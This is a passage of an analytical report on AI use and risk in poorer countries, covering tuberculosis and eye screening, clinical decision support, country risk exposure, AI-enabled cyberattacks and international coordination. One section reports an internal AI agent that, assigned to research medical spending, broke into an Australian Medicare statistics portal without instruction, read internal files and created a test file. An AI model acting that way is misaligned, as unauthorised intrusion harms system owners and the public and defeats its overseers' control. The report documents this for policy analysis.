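In poor countries' health services, AI use has gone furthest in tuberculosis screening. Software scores a chest X-ray for signs of the disease, and anyone who scores above a chosen threshold gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test. GHTC's *Closing the persistent gap in TB diagnosis* reports that the World Health Organization accepted such software as an alternative to human readers in 2021 and has since approved six products. These programs do one narrow job, so they aren't advanced AI. But where no radiologist checks the images, they are used at the deepest level, because the software's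 score alone determines who needs the laboratory test.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, analysed 52,835 people screened in and around Kampala. At the manufacturer's recommended score of 0.5, the software caught an estimated 79% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of people without the disease. A threshold of 0.1 raised the first figure to 90% and cut the second to 84%. In a group of 10,000 people with 80 cases, roughly the rate in that study, the results would be:

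| Threshold | Cases found | Laboratory tests needed | Tests per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | about 580 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 72 | about 1,700 | 24 |

The lower threshold finds nine more cases but uses about 130 more tests for each one. A programme short of test kits might reasonably keep the higher threshold. Both detection rates assume that 0.1% of people with the lowest scores had tuberculosis. If the share was 0.3%, the software caught 66% of cases at the higher threshold and 75% at the lower one.

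Scores also vary with the X-ray machine, the patients and the version of the software. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières has found that many users don't know they can change the threshold, and it has seen systems sit unused or be used incorrectly because nobody provided instructions or follow-up support (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025, *Scanned*).

*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial of whether the software helps patients. The trial assigned 1,462 adults at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus an AI-read X-ray. The median time to tuberculosis treatment was one day with the X-ray and 11 days with usual care, but only 15 people in the X-ray group and five in the usual-care group started treatment. After 56 days, 0.5%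 of each group had undiagnosed tuberculosis.

The X-ray package cost $19.92 more per person than usual care in Malawi, where income per person was about $400. MacPherson and colleagues estimated a 0% probability that the package was worth its cost, even if the country were willing to pay $1,200 for each extra year of life in full health, though they followed patients for only eight weeks.

The cost was similar in a much larger trial, *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026), which screened 20,023 adults in Lesotho and South Africa. AI-read X-rays found 69 of the 73 cases detected by either of two screening methods, at $5,454 per case, or about $19 per person screened. The trial compared AI alone with AI plus a blood test and had no group receiving usual care, so it can't show how many of those patients would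 soon have gone to a clinic anyway.

AI that reads X-rays looks like better value in clinics that already take them. The World Bank cites an Indian government assessment in Maharashtra that found the software cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. In Nigerian screening camps that had to bring portable machines, adding AI-read X-rays to a symptom check found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly. The Global Fund's *Quarterly Tuberculosis Update* (2026) lists mass chest-screening camps for the general population as a lower priority for funding.

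Uganda has just commissioned 14 portable X-ray units that use AI to screen for tuberculosis, according to HEJNU's *Uganda expands community TB screening with AI-powered mobile X-ray units*. Such a unit can cost up to $100,000 with accessories, software and a warranty. A Médecins Sans Frontières project in Manila screened about 100 people a day. If every Ugandan unit matched that rate on 250 days a year, they would reach 350,000 people, or less than 1% of the population.

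### Eye screening in Thailand and Bangladesh

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and photographs of the back of the eye show the damage early. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes when Google tested an AI tool for reading such photographs in 11 clinics there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The tool was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Uploading each image took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

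For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses. They attributed much of the trouble to a mismatch between the tool's image standards and the conditions in which nurses took the photographs. Rich countries have the same problem. In an American comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% of those from specialist clinics, which had a trained photographer.

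A hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, did much better with a different tool, which failed to grade only 3% of patients. Staff there had dilated every patient's pupils and could retake a bad picture. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, randomly assigned 105 clinic days to use the AI's verdict or ignore it. On days when the verdict counted, patients whom the AI cleared went home without seeing a specialist. Completed visits by patients with diabetes rose from 1.14 to 1.59 per specialist-hour, or 39.5%. (The World Bank describes this as 39.5% more patients screened per day, which is slightly different.)

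The specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day, so the whole gain came from the 331 people whom the AI handled alone. The gain also depended on a queue long enough to fill the free places, which is common in poorer countries. But the hospital didn't schedule more eye treatments per day, and the tool missed about 6% of people with the disease. The trial covered one hospital and three specialists, and Abramoff has ties to the tool's maker.

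Quick results may also lead more patients to attend referral appointments. In a Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5% of patients who got an immediate AI result attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a person to grade the image.

### Models on unfamiliar patients

AI that works in one hospital can fail in another because the patients, equipment or records differ. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a model that British researchers had trained to detect Covid-19 from blood tests and vital signs, and tested it on patients in Vietnam. They scored it by how often it ranked an infected patient above an uninfected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

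| Version of the model | British hospitals | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in Britain, unchanged | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Trained in Britain, then adjusted with data from Ho Chi Minh City | not tested | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Trained only on data from Ho Chi Minh City | not tested | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The unchanged model was close to useless in Hanoi. Adjusting it worked somewhat better than training a new one on local data, but both options require digital records and people who can train or adjust a model.

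The difference between rich and poor countries does not explain the whole drop. Both Vietnamese hospitals specialised in infectious diseases, and 65–75% of their patients in the data had Covid-19, compared with 4–12% in Britain. The model might also have done worse at a British infectious-disease hospital. The Vietnamese records also held fewer measurements, and cutting the British data down to match lowered the model's score by 5–10% even in Britain.

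### A general-purpose model in Kenyan clinics

General-purpose models may transfer better between countries, since they learn from a much wider range of text. The best test so far comes from Penda Health in Kenya. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, and clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda first tried a button, which clinicians often ignored, and then changed its tool to read the notes in the background and raise alerts automatically.

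Two studies of the automatic version reached different conclusions. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which covered about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

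Fewer errors in clinical records may change few outcomes, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the clinician writes down. Agweyu and colleagues found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but detecting an effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

The quality of the advice doesn't seem to have been the main limit. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool raised its most serious alert and judged 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice in full in only a fifth of those cases, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. A better model would help little if clinicians kept ignoring its advice. This is an argument for letting AI do more by itself, but the trial can't show whether that would be safe, because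 people could overrule every suggestion.

The model cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents that clinicians with the tool saved on antibiotics. The four-cent figure excludes the computers and digital records that Penda already had. Penda's clinics are also private, urban and better audited than most, so the benefit could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Few studies have measured the causal effects of AI health tools in low-resource settings. A review described by the World Bank found 9,762 studies of AI health tools, but only 57 covered tools for front-line staff that researchers had tested in such settings. Of those, 17 measured a causal effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care. The World Bank's summary makes research on medical AI in general sound worse than it is, because 17 is 0.2% of all the studies found but about 30% of the relevant ones. The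 bigger problem for a health ministry is that so few relevant studies exist.

### Approval, liability, records and payment

Poor countries can rely on approvals granted elsewhere. Google's eye tool had European clearance that also covered Thailand while the company was still waiting for the American regulator, so Thai patients got it before American ones. But those approvals focused on accuracy and didn't require evidence that patients did better. Makers had also tested many new devices in only one or two places, according to Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately*. Local rules can make devices less useful too. For example, some countries allow portable X-ray machines only inside lead-lined rooms, which removes the benefit of portability.

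Liability protections are harder to adopt from abroad. The maker of the Bangladeshi hospital's tool accepts contractual liability for the tool's mistakes, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. A clinic in a country with slow courts may struggle to enforce such a promise against a foreign company.

The kind of AI a clinic can use depends on how it keeps records. Penda's tool can read notes in the background because clinicians type them. In a clinic with paper notes, a nurse can still ask a chatbot on a phone, but only if she thinks to do so.

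Even after a tool is approved, someone has to pay for it. The United States approved the eye tool in 2018 but did not set a national payment rate until 2021. In low-income countries donors often pay, so the Global Fund's priorities can matter more than any national regulator's.

### Chatbots outside the health system

None of these obstacles applies when a doctor or patient uses a chatbot privately, so the gap between countries in private use should be closer to the gap in general chatbot use than to the gap in scanners.

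Patients get less out of chatbots than laboratory scores suggest. In one set of tests, chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy, but did worse than a web search when volunteers asked the questions, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the chatbots gave correct advice on what to do next 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how serious symptoms were. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions. For someone a day's walk from a clinic, the fair comparison is with no advice, but a chatbot that too often recommends staying at home could be worse than that.

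### A forecast for 2035

The ranges are judgements about the share of hospitals and larger clinics that will use AI in each way in 2035.

| Use of AI | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff consult general-purpose models | Over 95% | 90–98% | 70–90% |
| Built into routine diagnosis or treatment decisions that clinicians approve | 85–95% | 45–70% | 15–35% |
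| AI alone decides who needs further tests, for at least one disease | 35–60% | 30–55% | 15–35% |
| AI starts or changes treatment without approval of each case | 5–15% | 3–10% | Under 5% |

The gap is widest in the second row because that use depends most on digital records. It is narrower in the third because tuberculosis and eye disease give poorer countries a strong reason to let software work alone, and donors already buy the equipment. A hospital with a single AI-equipped X-ray unit counts as an adopter, so the third row is a poor measure of how many patients benefit.

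These figures assume that models keep improving, health aid stays near its present level and digital records spread steadily. If donors set up a body like Gavi for medical AI, with pooled purchasing, shared approval and funded help adapting tools to local conditions, the figures for low-income countries in the second and third rows could reach 40–60%. Deep cuts in aid would push both below 15%. A widely reported death caused by autonomous treatment would probably keep the figures in the last row near zero, except in countries where patients would otherwise get no care.

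The number of people each AI-equipped X-ray unit screens per year in low-income countries is the indicator to watch, because the number of units delivered doesn't show how much they are used. The pace in Manila implies about 25,000 people per unit per year. If Uganda's new units average more than 12,000 by 2028, the forecast ranges for low-income countries are probably about right. An average below 4,000 would mean the ranges are too high.

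## Which countries are exposed to which risks

How much harm AI could do to a country depends only partly on how much AI its hospitals, banks and utilities use. *Risk exposure* is a country's expected loss from AI, and the loss can come by three routes:

- *Own use.* Organisations in the country rely on AI that fails, such as X-ray software that misses tuberculosis because nobody adjusted it for local patients.
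- *Missing defences.* Someone attacks or defrauds organisations in the country, and AI tools they don't have would have stopped it. A water company that uses no AI at all can lose money this way.
- *AI elsewhere.* People or companies abroad use or release AI that harms the country, and better defences at home would have made little difference. For example, trading programs in New York could set off a crash that leaves a poor country unable to borrow.

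The routes overlap, since a foreign criminal's use of AI to break into a bank could count under missing defences or under AI elsewhere. Such a case is best counted under missing defences if tools available at the time would probably have stopped it, because the country can reduce that risk by itself.

### Three invented countries

Suppose a payment system failure would cause a loss of 100 units in each of three countries. The percentages are invented chances that the system fails in a given year by each route.

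| Country | Own use | Missing defences | AI elsewhere | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, good oversight | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.7 |
| Middling use, weak oversight | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Little use | 0.4% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 6.7 |

The expected loss is 100 times the sum of the three chances. This double-counts years in which the system fails by two routes, but changes the totals by little more than 0.1. The heavy user has fewer failures of its own AI than the middling user because its banks test their systems, monitor them and can switch them off.

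The middling user and the light user have the same expected loss but need opposite policies. Suppose each government can either slow AI adoption or speed it up. Slowing it halves the risk from the country's own use of AI but delays security tools, which raises the risk from missing defences by a fifth. Speeding it up doubles the risk from own use and halves the risk from missing defences.

| Country | Now | Slower adoption | Faster adoption |
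|---|---|---|---|
| Middling use, weak oversight | 6.7 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Little use | 6.7 | 7.7 | 4.1 |

An index that gave both countries the same risk score would be accurate and of no help to either government.

The example probably overstates the risk to light users by assuming that a failure does the same damage in every country. A country that uses little AI is likely to use more cash and paper, which would limit the damage. If a failure there caused a loss of 40 instead of 100, the country's expected loss would be 2.7, the same as the heavy user's. The example also leaves out the benefits of AI, such as diagnosing patients whom a clinic would otherwise miss.

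People who believe late adopters are safer tend to be thinking of this smaller loss and the smaller risk from these countries' own use of AI, while those who believe late adopters are more exposed are thinking of the defences these countries lack. Four episodes from before advanced AI are a rough test of both beliefs.

### Four earlier cases

In the late 1990s, engineers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. The US Commerce Department estimated that preventing this cost the US about $100 billion. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less, and the State Department let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia in case services collapsed. Very little went wrong in any of these countries. One of the more serious failures was in Britain, which had prepared well. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant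 women.

The Year 2000 bug only partly supports the idea that late adopters are safer. Russia depended less on computers than the United States did, but Italy and South Korea were heavily computerised and also escaped serious disruption. This may be because the American preparations were excessive, or because software companies sold the same corrected products everywhere, so that countries that spent little benefited from other countries' spending. The bug also had a known date, and no attacker was looking for whoever had prepared least.

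In May 2017 the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries with ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. In England it disrupted at least 81 of 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts and infected 595 family doctors' practices, according to the National Audit Office. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack, but every infected NHS organisation was running a version of Windows that was out of support or had not been updated.

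The losses from WannaCry fell on organisations that had digitised but not kept their systems up to date, many of them in rich countries. Clinics with paper records and hospitals that had installed the fix lost nothing.

Card fraud is the best evidence that criminals move towards the weakest defence. British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs between 2004 and 2006. The figures below, from the banks' payments association, are losses on British cards.

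| Where fraudsters used the cards | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| In British shops | £219 million | £73 million |
| Abroad | £93 million | £208 million |
| Online, by post or by phone | £151 million | £291 million |

(The rows overlap because some of the online fraud also took place abroad.) Fraud in British shops fell by two-thirds, but total card fraud was slightly higher in 2007 than in 2004. Criminals copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used them in countries whose shops didn't check the chip.

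The United States was the largest of those countries. In 2015 Barclays estimated that the country had 24% of the world's card spending and 47% of the world's card fraud, which makes fraud per dollar spent about 2.8 times as high as elsewhere. American shops had little reason to install chip readers until October 2015, when the card networks began making them pay for fraud that a reader would have prevented. By 2018 Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at shops with the new readers.

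This supports the claim that late adopters are more exposed, but the United States was late only in adopting chips as a defence. It had used cards earlier and more heavily than almost any other country. A country with few cards and no chips would also have had weak defences, but thieves would have found less to steal.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 had the opposite cause. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent customers a faulty update to its protective software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. These were less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. A later study in *JAMA Network Open* found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals it could measure.

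Late adopters were safer in this failure. China is not a late adopter, but it was also safer because its companies mostly buy security software from Chinese suppliers. The software that failed was meant to protect against attackers. A country that buys such software reduces its risk from missing defences but takes on some risk from its own use of the software, particularly if the software can change every machine at once without anyone's approval.

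Across the four cases, losses were highest where a country depended heavily on a technology and either neglected its defences or shared a single point of failure with other countries. Late adopters were usually safe while they had little to lose. They become less safe as soon as their banks and hospitals go online, and most are moving these services online faster than they are building security teams.

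### What AI has changed for attackers and defenders

AI has become much better at finding flaws in software, which helps whoever uses it first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at this that the company released it only to selected partners. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the model passed 68.6% of the expert-level security tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% a few weeks later. Both models are now several generations old by the field's standards.

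The same ability also helps defenders. After the Mythos announcement, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed six times as many security bugs a month as before. But Aldasoro and colleagues argue that attackers have a cost advantage, because they need to find only one way in while defenders have to protect everything all the time. Banco de España (2026), Spain's central bank, considers the balance between attack and defence uncertain. Both can be right, since the balance probably differs between a browser that updates itself overnight and a hospital system that nobody has updated for six years.

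For poorer countries, the price of an attack matters as much as the skill behind it. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that the computing for a complete simulated attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap models. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds. At $10,000 an attempt, a criminal must make at least $100,000 from each success to cover the computing, which rules out most small clinics and rural water companies. At $100 an attempt, the criminal needs only $1,000. Cheap models surely succeed less often, so the cost per successful attack falls by less than this, but the fall still removes some of the protection that poor organisations got from not being worth attacking.

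Defenders also have more flaws to repair. Newly reported critical software flaws averaged about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day from April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. If one flaw in 50 affects software that a particular hospital runs, its staff now have almost three urgent repairs a week, up from one in 2018–21.

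Organisations in poor countries are likely to fall behind AI-enabled cyber threats. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in May 2025 that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that keep pace with these threats and a large proportion that don't. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of about 95% or more. The forecast doesn't compare countries, and many of the vulnerable systems will be in Britain. But the vulnerable share should be larger where organisations use old or unlicensed software, since unlicensed copies often miss security updates. The software industry's trade group, BSA, estimated in 2018 that over half of the software on computers in the Middle East and Africa was unlicensed, compared with 16% in North America.

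Access to the newest defences is uneven too, and even rich countries can't count on it. British banks got Mythos at the end of April, about three weeks after it was announced, according to Computer Weekly. All but one of the leading AI providers that European finance uses are based outside the EU, and the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) warns that access to frontier models "cannot be assumed". The board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, also notes that the testing and approval regulators require before a bank changes its software can slow urgent repairs. Good oversight lowers the risk from a country's own use of AI but can raise the risk from missing defences, an effect the invented example ignored.

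The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) concludes that emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed because attackers look for weak defences. As with card fraud, the risk also depends on how much there is to steal. African police forces are seeing more AI in crime. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) reports that INTERPOL's 2026 assessment of 36 countries found AI was involved in 55% of reported cybercrimes. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million. "Involved" could mean anything from an AI-written message to an automated break-in, and part of the increase may come from better reporting. The higher figure is less than 0.02% of Africa's economic output, though many victims never go to the police.

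AI can harm people who don't use it and own little worth stealing. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers people who used its Claude models for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) lists Kenya, Sudan, Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the countries in Anthropic's case studies. Several of these countries rank near the bottom for AI use. Bengio and colleagues note that much of the evidence of AI in real attacks comes from AI companies' own analyses, which miss what people do with a competitor's model or one they run themselves.

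### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system without being told to. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then broke into a site that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

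| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
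| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The agent read parts of the system's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

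By the rule above, the breach counts mainly as harm from AI elsewhere. Australia's own use of AI did not contribute, since the portal was an ordinary website. Missing defences also played a part, because a similar agent working for the government might have found the flaw first. Australia was exposed because it had put a government service online, as more and more poor countries are doing.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach after 92 days, 83 of which passed before OpenAI sent its email. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of test and training runs. The agency evidently hadn't noticed the intrusion, though better monitoring in Canberra might have caught it. Australia has a round-the-clock security team, and confirming the problem still took five days. A country with a smaller team, or with no one reading the inbox, would have taken longer and might never have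 connected the damage with an AI company abroad.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, judged OpenAI's disclosure of the episode inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks, so officials were slow to see the wider importance of an accident. The review predicts more such incidents and mentions comparable ones outside Australia. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations and plans a regulator that can fine AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. OpenAI has less reason to listen to a small, poor country than to a rich one with a large market.

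### What regulators in poorer countries can afford

Countries often have weak oversight of AI because they lack the money for it. Few publish what they spend on supervising AI, so a comparison has to start from the cost of the work. Examining an AI system costs roughly the same whether it will serve five million people or three hundred million. If a team that examines hospital AI costs $2 million a year, it would take up about 300 times as large a share of Malawi's economy as of Britain's, because Britain's economy is about 300 times the size. Malawi's lower salaries may not reduce the cost much, since people who can test advanced AI can also work abroad or for the companies they inspect.

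The US Food and Drug Administration spends about $7 billion a year, more than half of Malawi's economic output. The World Health Organization has estimated that fewer than a third of the world's medicines regulators can do their whole job properly. Countries save money by relying on approvals from larger countries, but a foreign regulator doesn't check whether an AI tool still works on local patients.

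Passing a law is much easier than enforcing it. The World Bank warns in its 2026 development report that rules protect nobody without enforcement capacity. Many places lack even simple measures. Government guidelines on generative AI are rare in low- and lower-middle-income countries, according to the same report.

*World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman about another World Bank report, puts the share of countries with weak cybersecurity capacity at 77% among the emerging and developing economies with the highest financial-sector risks, and 12% among high-income countries. This exaggerates the gap between poorer and rich countries, because the first group contains only the riskiest poorer countries and the second contains all the rich ones, but the gap is probably still large.

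According to the same article, the median capital ratio (banks' own funds as a share of risk-weighted assets) of 1,415 banks in these economies was 18.2% in 2024. International rules require at least 8%, plus buffers. A typical bank could therefore absorb a sizeable theft. But capital doesn't restore a failed payment system, and an outage hurts households without savings within a day.

### Are fast adopters with weak oversight the most exposed?

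In the invented example, the country with moderate AI use and weak oversight was only as exposed as the country with light use, and changing a few numbers would make either one more exposed. Real data can't yet show which kind of country is more exposed, because the probabilities are unknown and no one keeps a cross-country record of AI failures in hospitals, banks and utilities. The best available indicator is whether a country's oversight keeps up with its use of AI.

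Financial regulators outside rich countries may be poorly equipped to oversee AI. In the Cambridge survey, the gap in advanced AI use between rich and other countries was about twice as wide among regulators as among financial firms. This is an imperfect measure, because a regulator can supervise AI without using much of it, but a regulator that has never used a general-purpose model will struggle to question a bank about one.

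Exposure also differs between sectors of the same country. Kenyans pay mostly by phone, so a long payments failure would do far more harm there than in a country where people still carry cash, but many Kenyan clinics could keep working without computers. The table therefore sorts services by situation instead of by country. This sorting is a judgement based on the sector forecasts and the cases above.

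| Situation | Where it is common | Most likely source of serious loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deep AI use, capable supervisors | Banks in rich countries | Own use, mostly through a supplier that many banks share |
| Fast AI use, thin supervision | Payments and small loans in middle-income countries | Own use and missing defences, in similar measure |
| Digital systems, old software, few security staff | Public hospitals and water companies in many countries, rich ones included | Missing defences |
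| Mostly paper, cash and manual switches | Rural clinics and power distributors in low-income countries | AI elsewhere, through crime, propaganda or economic shocks |

Countries that adopt AI quickly but oversee it weakly are probably the most exposed in payments and lending, because people there have few alternatives when a service stops and software already makes many decisions by itself. This claim is much weaker for electricity, because utilities in poorer countries will rarely let AI control a main grid before 2035, and old systems with poor security are the more immediate danger.

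Health care is the hardest sector to judge. A country that lets software read X-rays without supervision may harm some patients but also treat thousands whom no doctor would have seen. Counting only the failures would make that country look more exposed than a neighbour whose patients die undiagnosed. A government that should tighten oversight of lending apps may therefore have good reason to speed up AI screening for tuberculosis.

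### How shared suppliers turn a local failure into a global one

The risks discussed so far could affect one country at a time, but shared suppliers make them affect several countries at once. An expected loss calculated separately for each country doesn't include this effect.

Suppose ten countries each depend on an AI service that has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If they use ten unrelated suppliers, the chance that two or more countries lose the service in the same year is about 0.4%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If they all use one supplier, the chance that all ten lose it together is 1%. On average, 0.1 countries lose the service each year in both cases. But a country that loses it alone can borrow engineers, equipment or money from its neighbours, which is harder when all ten need the same engineers at the same time.

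A shared supplier may still be the better choice. If a large company's service fails once in 500 years and a small local one fails once in 100, each country that uses the large company has a fifth of the risk, but all of them fail at the same time. Big suppliers can afford better security, and the Year 2000 repairs reached countries that had paid for hardly any of them. However, because shared failures are rare and hit every country at once, no country gets practice in handling them.

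Most of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey, in both rich and poorer countries, use OpenAI's models, so a fault in one model could lead banks on several continents to reject the same kinds of good customers or approve the same kinds of fraudulent payments. People might take a while to notice, because the usual check is to compare one bank's results with another's, and these banks would make the same mistakes.

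The shared component may be much less visible than a famous AI model. In October 2026 the Australian government took several websites offline for repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age. Those flaws existed wherever anyone used the language. The IMF worries that AI can find weaknesses in common financial software faster than banks can repair them, leaving many institutions vulnerable at once. It thinks the closed, specialised software that many banks use offers some protection because it is harder to study than open-source code, but expects that protection to erode quickly.

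Sharing a program also weakens each user's incentive to look for flaws. Suppose 100 banks run the same program, a hidden flaw would cost each of them 1, and finding it costs 5. No bank gains by searching alone, although the search would save them 100 in total. Aldasoro and colleagues make this argument for coordinated scanning, which requires cooperation between countries. A bank in a small country might benefit without paying anything if someone else does the search and the bank installs the repair.

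A country doesn't need anyone else's agreement to keep a way to work when its supplier fails. After the CrowdStrike update, many hospitals went back to paper for a day or more. Countries that are digitising their clinics now still have nurses who know how to run a ward on paper, and shops that accept cash. Those skills and habits are easy to keep up if people use them occasionally, but they are likely to fade within a decade of everyone relying on the new system.

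## What uneven adoption does to international coordination

A country can keep paper records as a backup on its own, but other precautions require countries to cooperate, even though some countries use far more AI than others and can spend far more on controlling it. For example, no country can make an international payment network safe by itself, and a small country may have too few hospitals to notice a fault in software that thousands of hospitals use worldwide. How much the differences in AI use and spending matter depends on how the countries' efforts combine.

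### The weakest, the strongest and the sum

Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. They had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other cases. If each family on an island builds the sea wall in front of its own land, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the smallest contribution determines how well the island is protected. If several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, protection depends on the most accurate battery.

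With x₁, x₂ … xₙ as the contributions of n countries and X as the protection they all get, the rules are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂ … xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂ … xₙ)

Suppose three countries contribute 8, 5 and 2.

| Rule | Protection now | If the strongest country adds 1 | If the weakest country adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 3 |
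| Best shot | 8 | 9 | 8 |

In a weakest-link task, where the lowest effort sets the result for everyone, the strongest country gains nothing by doing more at home and should help fund the weakest country's defences. In a best-shot task, where only the highest effort counts, extra effort by the weakest country is wasted, and every country is tempted to leave the work to another. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. The weakest-link result is less reassuring for real countries, because a government may want to contribute but lack the money.

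The security of linked payment systems depends mostly on their least protected member. In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, to order the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out about $950 million. SWIFT's own systems were intact. A careful member can still limit the damage, as the New York bank did by blocking 30 of the 35 orders, but the other five, worth $101 million, went through.

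Developing safety tests is closer to a best-shot problem. Once someone has a good test of whether a model can hack into a bank, other governments gain little by developing their own. This is less true of tests that depend on local conditions. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data, and that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might involve mobile money and local languages. A laboratory in London could easily overlook such a scam when designing its tests.

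Countries can detect faults sooner by pooling their incident reports. Suppose a fault in a diagnostic tool causes a recognisable error in one clinic per thousand each year, and investigators need five cases to see the pattern. A country with 500 clinics would take ten years on average to record five cases, while ten such countries pooling their reports would take one.

### Why uneven adoption might prevent agreement

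The pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. Countries that depend on AI worry about its failures, while countries that barely use it worry about missing its benefits.
2. Countries that have seen few AI incidents have less reason to pay to prevent them.
3. Countries that are behind fear that safety rules will keep them there.
4. A useful agreement needs most of these countries.
5. So governments will agree late, or only on something vague.

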